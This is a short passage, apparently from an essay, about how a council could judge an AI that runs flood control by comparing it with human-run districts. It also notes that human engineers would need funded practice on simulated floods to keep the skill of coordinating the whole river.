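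The council could also judge the AI by comparing these districts' results with those of similar districts that the AI runs. But no one would learn from these districts how to coordinate the whole river, where the AI may have its greatest advantage. To learn that, the engineers would need regular practice on simulated floods, and the council would have to keep paying for it even in years when nothing went wrong.
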